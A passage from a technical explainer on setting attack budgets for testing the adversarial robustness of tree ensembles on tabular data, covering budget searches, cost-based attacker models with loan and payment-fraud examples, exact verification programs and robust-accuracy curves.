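where $\mathrm{Acc}$ is ordinary accuracy. A forest with an accuracy of 80% and a robust accuracy of 72% has a success rate of 0.10, so the attacker can spoil one in ten of its correct predictions. The procedure looks for the budget at which this rate is 10%.

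The formula requires robust accuracy. Adversarial accuracy, as the paper defines it, also counts wrong predictions that stay the same under perturbation, so using it would give this forest a success rate of −0.25 at a budget of zero. The adversarial accuracies in the paper's results are probably robust accuracies, because none is higher than the corresponding ordinary accuracy.

The search works as follows:

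1. Train the forest on 80% of the data and keep the other 20% for testing.
2. Guess a budget and use an exact solver to check, for each test input, whether a successful attack within it exists.
3. Calculate the success rate and use its slope to guess a better budget (the Newton–Raphson method). If this takes too many steps, interpolate between the two best guesses on either side of the target instead. If 0.01 gives a rate of 4% and 0.03 gives 16%, the next guess is 0.02.
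4. Repeat until the rate is within about two percentage points of the target, or until the two budgets on either side of it are about 0.000001 apart.

The program stores the smallest successful change it has found for each input. If that change fits within the new budget, the input is vulnerable and the program skips it. Checking each input against one budget can also be much easier for the solver than finding its exact minimum distance.

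Gerlach and colleagues chose a low target because attackers want to avoid detection. They cite detectors that catch more than 80% of attacks on images and up to 98% of attacks on tabular data, with few false alarms. They also expect robust training to help most against small changes. However, they set the budget without checking whether a detector would catch a change of that size. Their budget for a German credit dataset is about 400 times the one for the IEEE-CIS payment fraud data, and small changes are probably not that much easier to detect in payments.

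A different target gives a very different budget. *TabAttackBench* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on tabular data, chooses the budget at which an attack's success rate first levels off. These budgets varied widely between models and datasets. To make the comparison uniform, the benchmark uses the most frequent value for each attack, which was 0.3 for three of the attacks and 1 for the other three. The resulting budgets are no longer fitted to each dataset, which was the reason for calculating them.

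### Reading off a quantile

The success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs whose minimum distance is at most $\epsilon$. The $\epsilon$ that gives a 10% success rate is therefore the value a tenth of the way up the sorted list of these distances. The table shows invented distances for two forests, each with ten correctly classified test inputs.

| Input | Forest A | Forest B |
|---|---|---|
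| 1 | 0.0040 | 0.0040 |
| 2 | 0.0110 | 0.0041 |
| 3 | 0.0130 | 0.0042 |
| 4 | 0.0200 | 0.0043 |
| 5 | 0.0320 | 0.0044 |
| 6 | 0.0450 | 0.0045 |
| 7 | 0.0600 | 0.0046 |
| 8 | 0.0850 | 0.0047 |
| 9 | 0.1200 | 0.0048 |
| 10 | 0.3000 | 0.3000 |

A budget of 0.0040 gives a success rate of 10% for both forests. The other nine inputs don't affect this budget as long as their distances are larger. If the most fragile input of forest A had a distance of 0.0100 instead, the smallest suitable budget would be two and a half times as large, with the other inputs unchanged.

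At a slightly larger budget of 0.0050, attacks succeed on 10% of inputs for forest A but 90% for forest B. If someone retrains forest B and all its thresholds move 0.001 closer to the data, attacks will succeed on 90% of inputs at the old budget of 0.0040, which was meant to be a mild test.

### Applying the budgets to other models

Gerlach and colleagues used the calculated budgets to compare eight kinds of tree ensemble, including forests trained without robust splits. They retuned every ensemble's settings for both high accuracy and high robust accuracy at the calculated budget. These settings included the training budget, so it could differ from the test budget.

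If the budgets carried over from one forest to another, the retuned forests would have success rates near 0.10 or somewhat lower. The table gives the rates calculated from the paper's median accuracies. The budgets are means over ten repetitions, with standard deviations.

| Dataset | Budget | Ordinary forest: accuracy, robust accuracy | Success rate, ordinary forest | Success rate, ordinary boosted trees | Success rate, GROOT forest |
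|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 0.06 ± 0.02 | 73%, 70% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Wine | 0.05 ± 0.01 | 97%, 86% | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Ionosphere | 0.04 ± 0.01 | 92%, 83% | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Microsoft malware | 0.007 ± 0.005 | 58%, 41% | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Adult | 0.0033 ± 0.0009 | 85%, 84% | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| IEEE-CIS fraud | 0.000152 ± 0.000003 | 77%, 10% | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.01 |

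Only the rates for Wine and Ionosphere are close to the target. On Adult, a set of census records, the retuned forest and all the other models tested were almost immune to attack, so the budget was too small to show any difference between robust and ordinary training. Gerlach and colleagues attribute such cases to the second round of tuning, which favoured settings that made ordinary forests more robust.

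That explanation doesn't fit the fraud data, where the success rate rose from about 0.10 to 0.87 although the tuning rewarded robustness. The minimum distances may be tightly bunched, as in forest B, which would also explain why the budget varied by only 2% between repetitions. The paper doesn't discuss the increase. Its text describes the boosted trees on this dataset as more robust than the forest, but in its results the median robust accuracy is 3% for the boosted trees and 10% for the forest. For the malware data, the budgets differed so much between repetitions that their mean was bound to be too large for some of the forests.

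A calculated budget is thus specific to the forest used to calculate it. If the model's settings change, or boosted trees replace the forest, the budget may no longer correspond to a success rate of 10%. Recalculating it for every model would restore that rate but make the comparison between models useless, since each attack would be adjusted to the weaknesses of the model it targets. For this reason, Gerlach and colleagues fix one budget per dataset, so that all models are tested in the same way.

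Even with the small budget for the fraud data, the ordinary forest had a robust accuracy of only 10%, compared with an accuracy of 77% on unperturbed data. A GROOT forest had the same accuracy but a robust accuracy of 76%. Robust boosting with the method of Andriushchenko and Hein did slightly better, at 78%, but took 2,823 seconds to train, compared with 2.5 seconds for GROOT. Both methods apparently avoid thresholds very close to the data with almost no loss of accuracy. The result may have little relevance to actual fraud, because a budget of 0.00015 could be far smaller than any change a fraudster would bother to make.

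*FraudBench* (2026), which tests models for financial risk, uses a budget of 0.1 in standardised units on the same fraud data. This is more than 600 times the previous budget, though the two scales may differ. In its main experiment, an undefended neural network's area under the precision–recall curve, a measure of how well it picks out fraud, fell from 0.433 to 0.075. The benchmark presents this budget as a stress test, not as a model of what an attack would cost. Both budgets are valid as calculations, but they lead to very different tests of the same kind of model.

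The Adult budget also shows how much scale matters. A budget of 0.0033 would be hard to explain if the columns had kept their original units, because most of them contain whole numbers. With min-max scaling, it would be about a quarter of a year of age, which is too little to cross a threshold between two consecutive ages, but about 330 dollars of capital gains, which go up to 99,999 dollars. A few columns with very wide ranges may therefore have determined the budget for all of them.

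### Depth, number of trees and cheaper searches

To see how the size of the baseline affects the budget, Gerlach and colleagues repeated the search with forests of 5 to 125 trees and depths of 3 to 9. On Adult, German credit and the fraud data, deeper trees led to smaller budgets. Deeper trees have more thresholds, so some are likely to lie close to the test inputs. On Ionosphere, depth had no clear effect. The authors suggest that small trees already learn enough from such a small dataset, so further splits hardly matter.

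The number of trees had little or no effect once there were enough of them. The solver's running time rises steeply with both depth and the number of trees, and using a tenth of the trees made the search 10 to more than 1,000 times faster. Someone who plans to use 125 trees of depth 9 could therefore search with about a dozen trees of the same depth.

Reducing the depth is riskier, because shallow trees would give too large a budget on the bigger datasets. One could search at several small depths and extrapolate to the intended one, but Gerlach and colleagues did not test this. They also say that future work needs to confirm the savings from smaller forests. They see little need for such shortcuts on small datasets, where the full search is fast enough.

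The type of baseline also affects how long the search takes. In their experiments, ordinary boosted trees took about a tenth as long to verify as ordinary forests, although the solver's time also depended on the settings that tuning had selected. A search on boosted trees would be faster, but the budget it found would be specific to those trees. For some robust methods, verification also takes most of the time in the later stages. GROOT forests took 10 to 100 times longer to verify than to train, and every round of tuning requires both.

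### Choosing between the two calculations

The matching bound is best for a dataset with two classes, a few numeric features and many inputs. It requires no model, so it favours none of the methods in a comparison, and the three budgets test them at increasing difficulty. With dozens of features or mostly binary ones, a baseline model is better, if someone checks how quickly the success rate rises around the calculated budget. If increasing the budget by a few per cent raises the rate from 10% to 80%, a single budget is a poor basis for comparison.

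On the ionosphere data, the smallest distance between the classes allows budgets of up to 0.40, while the baseline forest gives 0.04. A difference in how the papers scaled the features could not explain a gap this large. The first budget is what an ideal classifier could withstand on 351 known inputs, and the second is the point at which a particular kind of forest begins to fail.

Either calculation can also check a budget chosen another way. If the matching bound at that budget is close to the share of the more common class, no model can be much more accurate under attack than one that always predicts that class, and the features may not contain enough information to resist the attacker. If attacks within the budget rarely succeed against an ordinary model, robust training can improve little.

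Neither calculation uses information about the attacker. For the insurer, the two classes meet at the legal limit, and the matching bound falls quickly if many of the recorded drivers were just over it. If the police stop more borderline drivers next year, the calculated budgets shrink, even though drivers can still lower their readings by as much as before.

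## Setting the budget from what an attacker or an error can do

The insurer can also base the budget on what drivers can do. Suppose alcohol readings fall by about 0.015 an hour and the police test every driver within two hours of an accident. A driver who delays the test can lower the reading by up to 0.03 and has no reason to raise it, so the limits for this feature are 0.03 downwards and zero upwards. These limits would stay the same if next year's data had more borderline drivers.

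The same questions apply to each column of a table: who can change the value, in which direction, how far, and how much effort or money that would take.

### Which features an attacker can change

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, studied the IEEE-CIS payment data, for which Gerlach and colleagues calculated a budget of 0.00015. Kireev and colleagues assumed that a fraudster can change only three categorical features, the payment card type, the email domain and the device type, and that each change costs the fraudster money. A budget of 0.00015 lets an attacker change every numeric column slightly but is far too small to replace one category with another, so no change is possible under both descriptions of a fraudster.

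An attacker may be able to change many features. Kireev and colleagues assumed that applicants could change 28 of the 33 features in a dataset of home-loan applications.

The simplest defence is to train without the features on the list, which makes a budget unnecessary. Kireev and colleagues tried this on three datasets. Average accuracy fell only from 77.5% to 77.3% for detecting automated Twitter accounts, so robust training could help only on the other two datasets, where accuracy fell from 75.5% to 68.5% for payment fraud and from 68.0% to 55.6% for home loans.

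Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, suggest how to rank the remaining features by how hard they are to change. One consideration is money, since registering a new domain name costs less than renting a server. Some changes would break the attack; for example, a website that secretly mines cryptocurrency cannot remove its mining function. Others attract attention, such as posting more tweets than 99% of users. The difficulty also depends on the direction of the change, because adding a redundant library to a malicious program is easier than removing one that it needs.

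### Where the true label would change

A budget is too large if it allows changes that make the new prediction correct. When Kantchelian and colleagues retrained boosted trees on altered images of handwritten twos and sixes, they let the attacker change at most 28 of the 784 pixels, because that is too few to make a two look like a six.

For tabular data, Kireev and colleagues reject the requirement. They consider any change that an attacker can make and afford a threat, whether or not the true class stays the same.

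A limit based on the true label is necessary for changes to an applicant's real circumstances, but not for false entries. A forged payslip doesn't affect the applicant's ability to repay, so the true label stays the same however much it overstates income. But an applicant who pays off a debt may become someone who will repay the new loan, in which case approval is correct.

### Limits for accidental error

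For accidental error, the limits depend on how each value is measured and recorded. Rounding to the nearest unit $u$ shifts a value by at most $u/2$. An instrument with a tolerance of $a$ adds up to $a$ more, so the limit is $a+u/2$ in each direction. For example, a breath-alcohol meter accurate to 0.005 that displays two decimals has a limit of 0.01. Age in completed years has different limits in each direction. A recorded age of 40 means anything from 40 to just under 41, so the limits are zero downwards and one year upwards.

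For many instruments, the standard deviation of the error is known, but there is no maximum error. If the errors are normally distributed, a limit of two standard deviations covers about 95% of them in one column. But with 20 independent columns, all the errors lie inside the box only about 39% of the time. Raising that to 95% requires a limit of about three standard deviations for each column.

The infinity norm suits such errors better than it suits most attackers, because an error in one column doesn't limit the size of errors in the others. It still describes a worst case, and a prediction that fails only if 20 readings are all wrong by nearly the maximum, each in the harmful direction, will rarely fail by accident. These limits also don't cover gross mistakes, such as an extra zero at the end of an income.

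### A worked example with loan applications

A hypothetical lender offers loans of 500 to 10,500 euros and wants its six-feature model to withstand manipulation by applicants who would not repay. The table gives each feature's range in the data, the largest changes an applicant could make to it, and what those changes would cost in euros.

| Feature and range | What an applicant can do | Largest decrease | Largest increase | Price | Largest change as share of range |
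|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, 18 to 98 | Nothing: the lender checks an identity document | 0 | 0 | – | 0% |
| Monthly income, 0 to 20,000 | Forge a payslip, but the lender queries a gap of more than 400 between payslip and bank statement | 0 | 400 | 100 | 2% |
| Account balance, 0 to 50,000 | Borrow money for a day | 0 | 5,000 | 50 | 10% |
| Late payments in the past year, 0 to 12 | Dispute one entry | 1 | 0 | 30 | 8% |
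| Months at current address, 0 to 480 | State any number | 480 | 480 | 0 | 100% |
| Amount requested, 500 to 10,500 | Ask for less | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 10% |

The lender limits changes to the amount requested so that the true label stays the same. An applicant who could not repay 10,000 euros might well repay 2,000, so the lender judges that a request reduced by more than 1,000 euros is a different loan.

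No single budget after min-max scaling matches the last column. A budget of 0.10 lets the attacker change age by eight years, which is impossible, and income by 2,000 euros, which is five times the real limit. It also limits the change in time at the current address to 48 months, although the attacker can misstate this by any amount. A budget of 0.02 is right for income but too small to remove a late payment or to cover most of the possible increase in the balance. Only a budget of 1 covers every attack in the table, but it also lets the attacker turn any applicant into any other.

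Setting a separate limit for each feature and each direction of change solves these problems. The number of months at the current address is better left out of the model, since any applicant can change it enough to cross any threshold.

### Whether cost-based limits produce better trees

Chen, Wang and colleagues used links posted by Twitter spammers to test separate limits on how far each feature can decrease and increase. The 25 features describe the account and the chain of redirects behind a link. They set each limit by rating the burden of the change on the spammer as negligible, low, medium or high. Sending more tweets is a medium burden because it makes the account look suspicious. Shortening the geographical distance covered by the chain is a high burden because spammers have little control over where their machines are.

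They compared the resulting boosted trees with trees trained by the earlier method of Chen, Zhang and colleagues under a uniform infinity-norm budget. The last column shows the smallest weighted change needed for a successful attack, on average. This version of the measure weights each unit of change by 1 for features in the negligible class, 2 in the low class and 3 in the other two.

| Training limits | Accuracy | False positive rate | Average attack cost |
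|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 0.9% | 0.009 |
| 0.03 for all features | 96.6% | 5.5% | 0.070 |
| 0.05 for all features | 94.5% | 7.3% | 0.109 |
| 0.10 for all features | 91.9% | 12.0% | 0.133 |
| 0.09 negligible, 0.06 low, 0.03 medium and high | 97.8% | 2.7% | 0.090 |
| 0.30 negligible, 0.20 low, 0.10 medium and high | 92.3% | 12.2% | 0.044 |

The smaller cost-based limits gave better results than the uniform budget of 0.03 in every column. Chen, Wang and colleagues say this is because the uniform budget gives the attacker an equally large range on every feature. But the cost-based limits are at least 0.03 everywhere, so they allow every change the uniform budget allows and more.

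The training algorithm also differed and is a more likely cause. The new algorithm assigns ambiguous examples to the left or right one at a time, choosing the side that makes the split worse, whereas the earlier one compares four fixed assignments. On four standard datasets, where both algorithms used uniform budgets, the new one raised the average minimum distance by 25% over the earlier one, compared with the 29% difference in attack cost here.

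Uniform budgets of 0.05 and 0.10 also led to higher attack costs than any of the 19 sets of cost-based limits did, under all four versions of the attack cost in the paper. The models with uniform budgets were usually less accurate, but one cost-based model had the same accuracy as the model with a uniform budget of 0.05 and still had a lower attack cost. However, its false positive rate was also lower, at 5.9%.

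Larger cost-based limits could even lower the cost of attacks, as the last row shows. Chen, Wang and colleagues therefore recommend tuning the limits. Tuning makes sense for training, but the test limits should still match what the attacker can do, even if a model trained with smaller limits does better on that test. For models with thousands of features, they suggest a uniform budget by default and special limits for selected features.

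### When changes share one budget

A box lets the attacker make every permitted change at once. In the loan example, forging a payslip, borrowing money for a day and disputing a late payment cost 180 euros in total. An applicant with 100 euros can afford either the forged payslip or the other two changes, but the box allows all three together.

The program that Kantchelian and colleagues use to find the smallest successful change can take such prices into account. It minimises

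$$\sum_i \alpha_i\,\mathbf{1}\{x'_i\neq x_i\}$$

where $x'$ is the changed input and $\alpha_i$ is the price of changing feature $i$ at all. With prices of 100, 50 and 30 euros, and the limits in the table as extra conditions, the result is the price of the cheapest successful attack on an application. The lender can compare that price with what an applicant is likely to spend.

Prices can also depend on how far a feature moves. Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2019), in *TREANT*, describe an attacker by a total budget $K$ and a set of rules of the form

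$$[a,b]\ \xrightarrow{\;f\;}_{k}\ [\delta_l,\delta_u]$$

If feature $f$ lies between $a$ and $b$, the attacker may add any amount between $\delta_l$ and $\delta_u$ to it, which uses $k$ of the budget. The attacker can apply such rules repeatedly and in any order until the budget runs out.

In a dataset on credit-card customers, for example, one rule lowers a bill by 4,000 Taiwan dollars and uses 10 units of the attacker's budget, if the bill is between 20,000 and 500,000. The attacker can lower a bill of 26,000 to 22,000 and then to 18,000, but no further, even with budget left.

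A box cannot allow a large change to any one feature while excluding large changes to several at once. The rules for a set of census records can, because each change uses part of a shared budget. Lowering a person's level of education by one uses 20 units, adding up to 2,000 dollars of capital gains uses 50, and adding up to four weekly working hours uses 100. Three changes of category, such as claiming never to have married, use 1 each. With a budget of 120, the attacker can lower education by six levels, or add 4,000 dollars, or add four hours. A box large enough to allow each of these changes also allows all of them together with the three changes of category, which would use 323 units. Chen, Wang and colleagues regard their limits as equally expressive, but those limits apply to each feature separately and so cannot exclude that combination.

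TREANT, the training algorithm in the same paper, tracks how much of the budget the attacker has used on each training example as the example moves down the tree. A change that uses much of the budget near the root therefore leaves less for changes further down. The table compares TREANT with two earlier methods on the credit-card data, using the area under the ROC curve under attack. This is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, and a value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

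| Attacker's budget | Adversarial boosting (Kantchelian and colleagues) | Robust trees (Chen, Zhang and colleagues) | TREANT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.749 | 0.748 | 0.765 |
| 30 | 0.661 | 0.655 | 0.745 |
| 40 | 0.660 | 0.632 | 0.744 |
| 60 | 0.622 | 0.613 | 0.744 |

With a budget of 60, TREANT was 80.9% accurate under attack, compared with 77.7% and 75.9% for the other methods. A model that always predicts the more common class would be 78% accurate, so the other two were no longer useful by this measure.

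All three methods trained against the same rules and budgets, so the table compares training algorithms. It doesn't show how a model trained with an ordinary infinity-norm budget would have done against this attacker.

The results matter in practice because the estimated budget may be wrong. Training TREANT with a much smaller budget made it only slightly less robust against the strongest attacker, but the robust trees sometimes became suddenly worse as the training budget changed.

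### What an attack is worth

Even a budget in euros may be wrong if it is the same for every input. Kireev and colleagues give each input $x$ a gain $g(x)$, the attacker's revenue from a successful attack. The attacker goes ahead only if the profit is at least some margin $\tau$. If $c(x,x')$ is the total cost of changing $x$ into $x'$, and changing the input doesn't affect the gain, then

$$g(x)-c(x,x')\ge\tau\quad\text{is the same condition as}\quad c(x,x')\le g(x)-\tau$$

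so the budget depends on the input. A fraudster who wants a profit of at least 400 euros can spend up to 100 on obtaining a loan of 500, but up to 9,600 on a loan of 10,000. The second amount easily covers every change in the lender's table. The risk of getting caught also fits into this formula, as an expected loss to subtract from the gain.

On the payment data, attacks costing at most 10 dollars succeeded on 45% of correctly classified inputs, averaged over a logistic regression, an XGBoost model and a neural network. The success rate rose to 57% with a 30-dollar limit and 68% with no limit. These figures come from a fast search that repeatedly picks the change with the greatest effect on the model's score per dollar. The search can miss successful attacks, so the true rates may be higher.

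Kireev and colleagues trained neural networks for home loans with two kinds of cost limit. Using the same limit for every applicant gave little protection against an attacker seeking profit, and with a limit of 4,000, the attacker made more profit than against an undefended network. Limits that grew with the attacker's gain worked better. In one setting, they cut the attacks' success rate by 40% without any loss of accuracy. The experiment compared only these two kinds of limit, so it doesn't measure the advantage of either over the infinity norm.

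Their training method needs gradients, so it doesn't work for trees. But a similar adjustment is possible because the method of Chen, Wang and colleagues accepts limits that differ between training examples. A lender could use wider limits for larger loans and set them to zero for applicants who would repay.

### Categories and linked columns

Costs can cover numeric and categorical features together, whereas a norm requires converting the categories to numbers first. The Gower distance, an older measure for mixed data, is a simpler alternative. In its usual form, it averages the contributions of all features. A numeric feature contributes its change divided by the feature's range, and a categorical feature contributes 1 if it changes and 0 if it stays the same.

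The Gower distance avoids the arbitrary order that numbering categories creates. Gerlach and colleagues suggest that distances designed for tabular data could replace their own numbering. But the Gower distance gives any change of category the same weight as moving a number across its whole range. Switching from an Android phone to an iPhone would count as much as raising a monthly income from 0 to 20,000 euros. Kireev and colleagues note that their costs resemble this distance but have no fixed upper limit and can rise unevenly with the size of a change.

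Some combinations of values are impossible at any price. The program of Kantchelian and colleagues can exclude many of them, because it represents each test in the ensemble by a variable that is 1 if the test is true and 0 otherwise. In the one-hot encoding of four employment statuses, let $p_i$ be 1 if column $i$ is below 0.5. Exactly one column is active when

$$p_1+p_2+p_3+p_4=3$$

The solver rejects any other sum. For $K$ categories, the sum has to be $K-1$.

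Other links between columns can be written similarly. Suppose unemployed applicants never have a salary above 500 euros. Let $u$ be 1 for applicants who are not unemployed and $s$ be 1 for salaries of at most 500 euros, with both 0 otherwise. The condition $u+s\ge 1$ then excludes unemployed applicants with higher salaries. A link such as "the average payment is the total divided by the number of payments" is harder to include, because the program accepts only linear conditions.

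A proof of robustness that ignores these conditions still holds when they are added, so an auditor can run the simpler test first and add the conditions only for inputs that fail it. The conditions are harder to use in training because robust splits treat each feature separately.

### The price of relying on judgement

A budget based on the application is only as accurate as the estimates behind it. Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues chose which features their attackers could change after examining each feature's importance and distribution of values, so their rules are only partly based on knowledge of real attackers. One rule for the credit-card data lets the attacker raise the amount of credit granted, which the bank normally decides. The budget's units also have no meaning outside each set of rules, so it is hard to say whether a budget of 60 on that dataset is more or less severe than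 120 on the census records.

These difficulties help explain why researchers still use the infinity norm. Gerlach and colleagues chose it in 2025 because it is the most studied norm. Vos and Verwer concede that an attacker limited by a norm can be unrealistic, and call for work on more realistic attacks.

Kireev and colleagues point out that a defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs, because a model that withstands one attacker also withstands another who pays more for the same changes. In the loan example, a lender unsure whether a forged payslip costs 50 or 100 euros could assume 50.

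An overly cautious budget reduces accuracy. When Kireev and colleagues trained on the payment data with a cost limit of 30 dollars, accuracy fell so far that leaving out the three changeable features would have been better.

A lender can still use published results at a shared infinity-norm budget to decide which training methods to try, as long as it then tests the resulting models against its own table of limits.

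## Testing at several budgets instead of one

The lender's limits are estimates, so an applicant might manage to borrow 7,500 euros for a day instead of 5,000. Robust accuracy calculated for 5,000 euros doesn't show how well the model would do at 7,500. Testing at several budgets shows how much robust accuracy depends on the estimate, and whether one model beats another at all the tested budgets or only at some of them.

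### From minimum distances to a curve

One minimum distance per test input is enough to obtain robust accuracy at every budget. Misclassified inputs get a distance of zero, as in the definition of Andriushchenko and Hein. After sorting the distances, one reads off the share that exceeds the budget:

$$\mathrm{RA}(\epsilon)=\frac{\text{number of test inputs with distance greater than }\epsilon}{n}$$

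Suppose two models have these distances on ten test inputs:

- Model A: 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.25, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.50
- Model B: 0 (misclassified), 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.11, 0.12, 0.13, 0.14, 0.15, 0.16

| Budget | Robust accuracy of A | Robust accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 90% |
| 0.05 | 60% | 90% |
| 0.10 | 50% | 60% |
| 0.20 | 50% | 0% |

The two curves cross twice. Model A is better at budgets below 0.02, model B is better from 0.03 to just under 0.11, and A is better again from 0.12. A researcher who tested only at 0.05 would recommend B, and one who tested only at 0.20 would recommend A.

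The average minimum distance is 0.200 for A and 0.108 for B, so it ranks A above B, while robust accuracy at 0.05 ranks B above A. The average equals the area under the curve, because an input with distance $r$ adds $1/n$ to the curve's height at every budget from 0 to $r$. It therefore gives a budget of 0.45 as much weight as one of 0.05. If no attacker can move a feature by more than 0.15, any distance beyond that has no practical value, so one can cap distances at 0.15 before averaging. The averages are then 0.095 for A and 0.107 for B, which ranks B above A.

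Crossings also occur in published results. On the RNA data, Andriushchenko and Hein's ordinary trees made fewer errors than their robust trees when there was no attack but more at a budget of 0.025, so the two error curves must cross somewhere in between. The ordinary trees are the better choice for perturbations smaller than the crossing point, but a test at one budget can't locate that point.

The lender can also draw a curve, even though its limits differ between features, by multiplying all of them by a common factor. At a factor of 1.5, the balance can rise by 7,500 euros and the stated income by 600, while age stays fixed. An application's minimum distance is then the smallest factor at which an attack succeeds. If that factor is just above 1, the approval or refusal depends on the estimates being right.

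### Where the steps fall

The curve falls in steps because a growing box gives the attacker a new option only when one of its edges reaches another threshold, as in the three-stump example. For an ensemble of $T$ stumps, Andriushchenko and Hein note that the worst score within the budget takes at most $T+1$ different values as the budget grows. The prediction fails at one of these values and stays wrong at every larger budget, so each input contributes one downward step to the curve, at a budget equal to the distance between one of its feature values and a threshold.

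If the features take few values, many inputs become vulnerable at the same budget. For example, a count of late payments from 0 to 20 has values 0.05 apart after min-max scaling, and thresholds halfway between them lie 0.025, 0.075 or 0.125 away from the data. If every feature had this form, a budget of 0.02 would change nothing, and budgets of 0.03 and 0.07 would give identical results. Robust accuracy could then fall sharply between 0.07 and 0.08. Anyone who reports a single budget for such data should say how close it is to the nearest budget at which robust accuracy can change.

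The steps also make an input's minimum distance easier to calculate. If a model has 1,000 thresholds, that distance is one of at most 1,000 known numbers, ignoring the tiny margin needed to cross a threshold. A binary search over the sorted list finds it with about ten yes-or-no checks.

### The exact program for the minimum distance

Kantchelian and colleagues compute the minimum distance with a mixed-integer linear program. Such a program consists of linear equations and inequalities, some variables that must be whole numbers, and a quantity to minimise. General-purpose solvers can then search for the best solution. The program has three kinds of variables:

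- A **predicate variable** $p$ for each distinct test, such as $x_1<0.50$. It is 1 if the changed input satisfies the test and 0 if not. Trees that contain the same test share the variable.
- A **leaf variable** $l$ for each leaf, which is 1 if the changed input ends up there and 0 otherwise.
- One **bound variable** $b$, the infinity-norm size of the change.

A single tree with two levels of splits is enough to show all the constraints. Let $p_1$ stand for $x_1<0.50$, $p_2$ for $x_2<0.44$ and $p_3$ for $x_2<0.35$.

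| Leaf | Condition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $l_1$ | $x_1<0.50$ and $x_2<0.44$ | −2 |
| $l_2$ | $x_1<0.50$ and $x_2\ge 0.44$ | +1 |
| $l_3$ | $x_1\ge 0.50$ and $x_2<0.35$ | −1 |
| $l_4$ | $x_1\ge 0.50$ and $x_2\ge 0.35$ | +2 |

The input (0.40, 0.30) reaches the first leaf and gets a score of −2. To find the smallest change that makes the score zero or more, the solver minimises $b$ subject to the following constraints:

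| Constraint | Purpose |
|---|---|
| $p_3\le p_2$ | A value below 0.35 is also below 0.44 |
| $l_1+l_2+l_3+l_4=1$ | The input reaches exactly one leaf |
| $l_1+l_2=p_1=1-(l_3+l_4)$ | The root's test decides which half of the tree contains that leaf |
| $l_1\le p_2\le 1-l_2$ | The first leaf requires $x_2<0.44$, and the second rules it out |
| $l_3\le p_3\le 1-l_4$ | The third leaf requires $x_2<0.35$, and the fourth rules it out |
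| $-2l_1+l_2-l_3+2l_4\ge 0$ | The prediction changes |
| $0.10\,(1-p_1)\le b$ | The change to $x_1$ is at most $b$ |
| $0.14-0.09\,p_2-0.05\,p_3\le b$ | The change to $x_2$ is at most $b$ |

The constraints for the lower splits are inequalities because the input may never reach them. If it goes right at the root, both $l_1$ and $l_2$ are 0, and $p_2$ can take either value.

The last two rows turn the predicate variables into distances. If $x_2$ stays below 0.35, $p_2$ and $p_3$ are 1 and the left side is zero. If $x_2$ moves to between 0.35 and 0.44, $p_3$ becomes 0 and the left side is 0.05, the distance to the nearer threshold. Beyond 0.44, the left side is 0.14. Every feature has one such row, and $b$ must be at least as large as every row's left side, so minimising $b$ minimises the largest change to any feature.

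The solver sets $p_1=0$, $p_2=1$ and $p_3=0$, which leads to the fourth leaf with $b=0.10$. The alternative, reaching the second leaf by raising $x_2$ alone, needs $b=0.14$.

Each additional tree adds its own leaf variables and constraints, and the inequality for the prediction adds up the leaf values of all trees. The program grows in proportion to the size of the model, but the solving time can grow much faster. Kantchelian and colleagues reduce the work by requiring only the predicate variables to be whole numbers. The leaf variables may take any value from 0 to 1, but the other constraints force each one to be 0 or 1.

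Even so, when the researchers applied the solver to boosted trees hardened by retraining on altered images, it was still searching after a day on a six-core machine. They settled for the best solution after an hour, starting from one that a fast attack had found. Its size is only an upper limit on the minimum distance, because a smaller successful change may exist, so a curve that includes unfinished searches can be too high. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (2020) mentions an integer program that is about four times faster, but it requires every feature to have only two possible values, which makes infinity-norm distances uninformative.

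### Checking one budget at a time

It usually takes less computation to fix the budget and check only whether a successful change exists. In the program, this means replacing $b$ by $\epsilon$ and dropping the minimisation. The solver can stop at the first solution it finds, and every test whose threshold lies outside the box has a known result, so its variable is no longer needed. At a budget of 0.12 in the example, $x_2$ can't reach 0.44, which fixes $p_2$ at 1 and rules out the second leaf.

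Andriushchenko and Hein found that this version was about a hundred times faster on average. Checking their robust trees on all 1,990 test images of twos and sixes took 2.6 minutes, but the check for all ten digits still took 5.5 days.

A few such checks per input are enough to plot the share of inputs that survive at each budget. An input that survives one budget survives all smaller ones, and an input that fails at one budget fails at all larger ones. Seven budgets therefore need only three checks per input, starting with the middle budget and then taking the middle of those still undecided. The share can't rise as the budget grows, so between two tested budgets it lies between the two measured values.

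### What an attack and a bound each prove

For large models, even one exact check per input may take too long. An attack is faster and gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. An incomplete verifier, which proves some predictions robust and leaves the others undecided, gives a lower bound. Running both at several budgets produces two curves, and the true robust accuracy lies between them.

Andriushchenko and Hein computed the exact robust accuracy and both bounds for many models, which shows how far apart the bounds can be. One bound comes from a random search attack, and the other comes from a verifier that adds up the values of the worst reachable leaf in each tree. The table gives robust accuracy at one budget per dataset. "Retrained" means the training data included inputs altered by the same attack.

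| Data and model | Upper bound from attack | Exact | Proven lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten ones and fives, ordinary trees of depth 4 | 40.9% | 9.3% | 4.0% |
| Diabetes, ordinary trees of depth 8 | 31.2% | 16.9% | 8.4% |
| Sandals and sneakers, ordinary trees of depth 4 | 16.0% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Two traffic signs, retrained trees of depth 8 | 93.9% | 86.7% | 86.5% |
| Same signs, robustly trained trees of depth 8 | 89.5% | 89.4% | 88.7% |

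For the traffic signs, the attack ranks the two models in the wrong order. The retrained trees appear more than four points ahead, but the exact check shows they are almost three points behind. They had probably learned to resist this particular attack better than other changes of the same size. To be sure one model is better at a given budget, its proven lower bound has to exceed the upper bound that the attack gives for the other model.

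The proven bound is also much cheaper than the exact check. On the ten digits it took 4.6 seconds instead of 5.5 days.

### How attacks on trees go wrong

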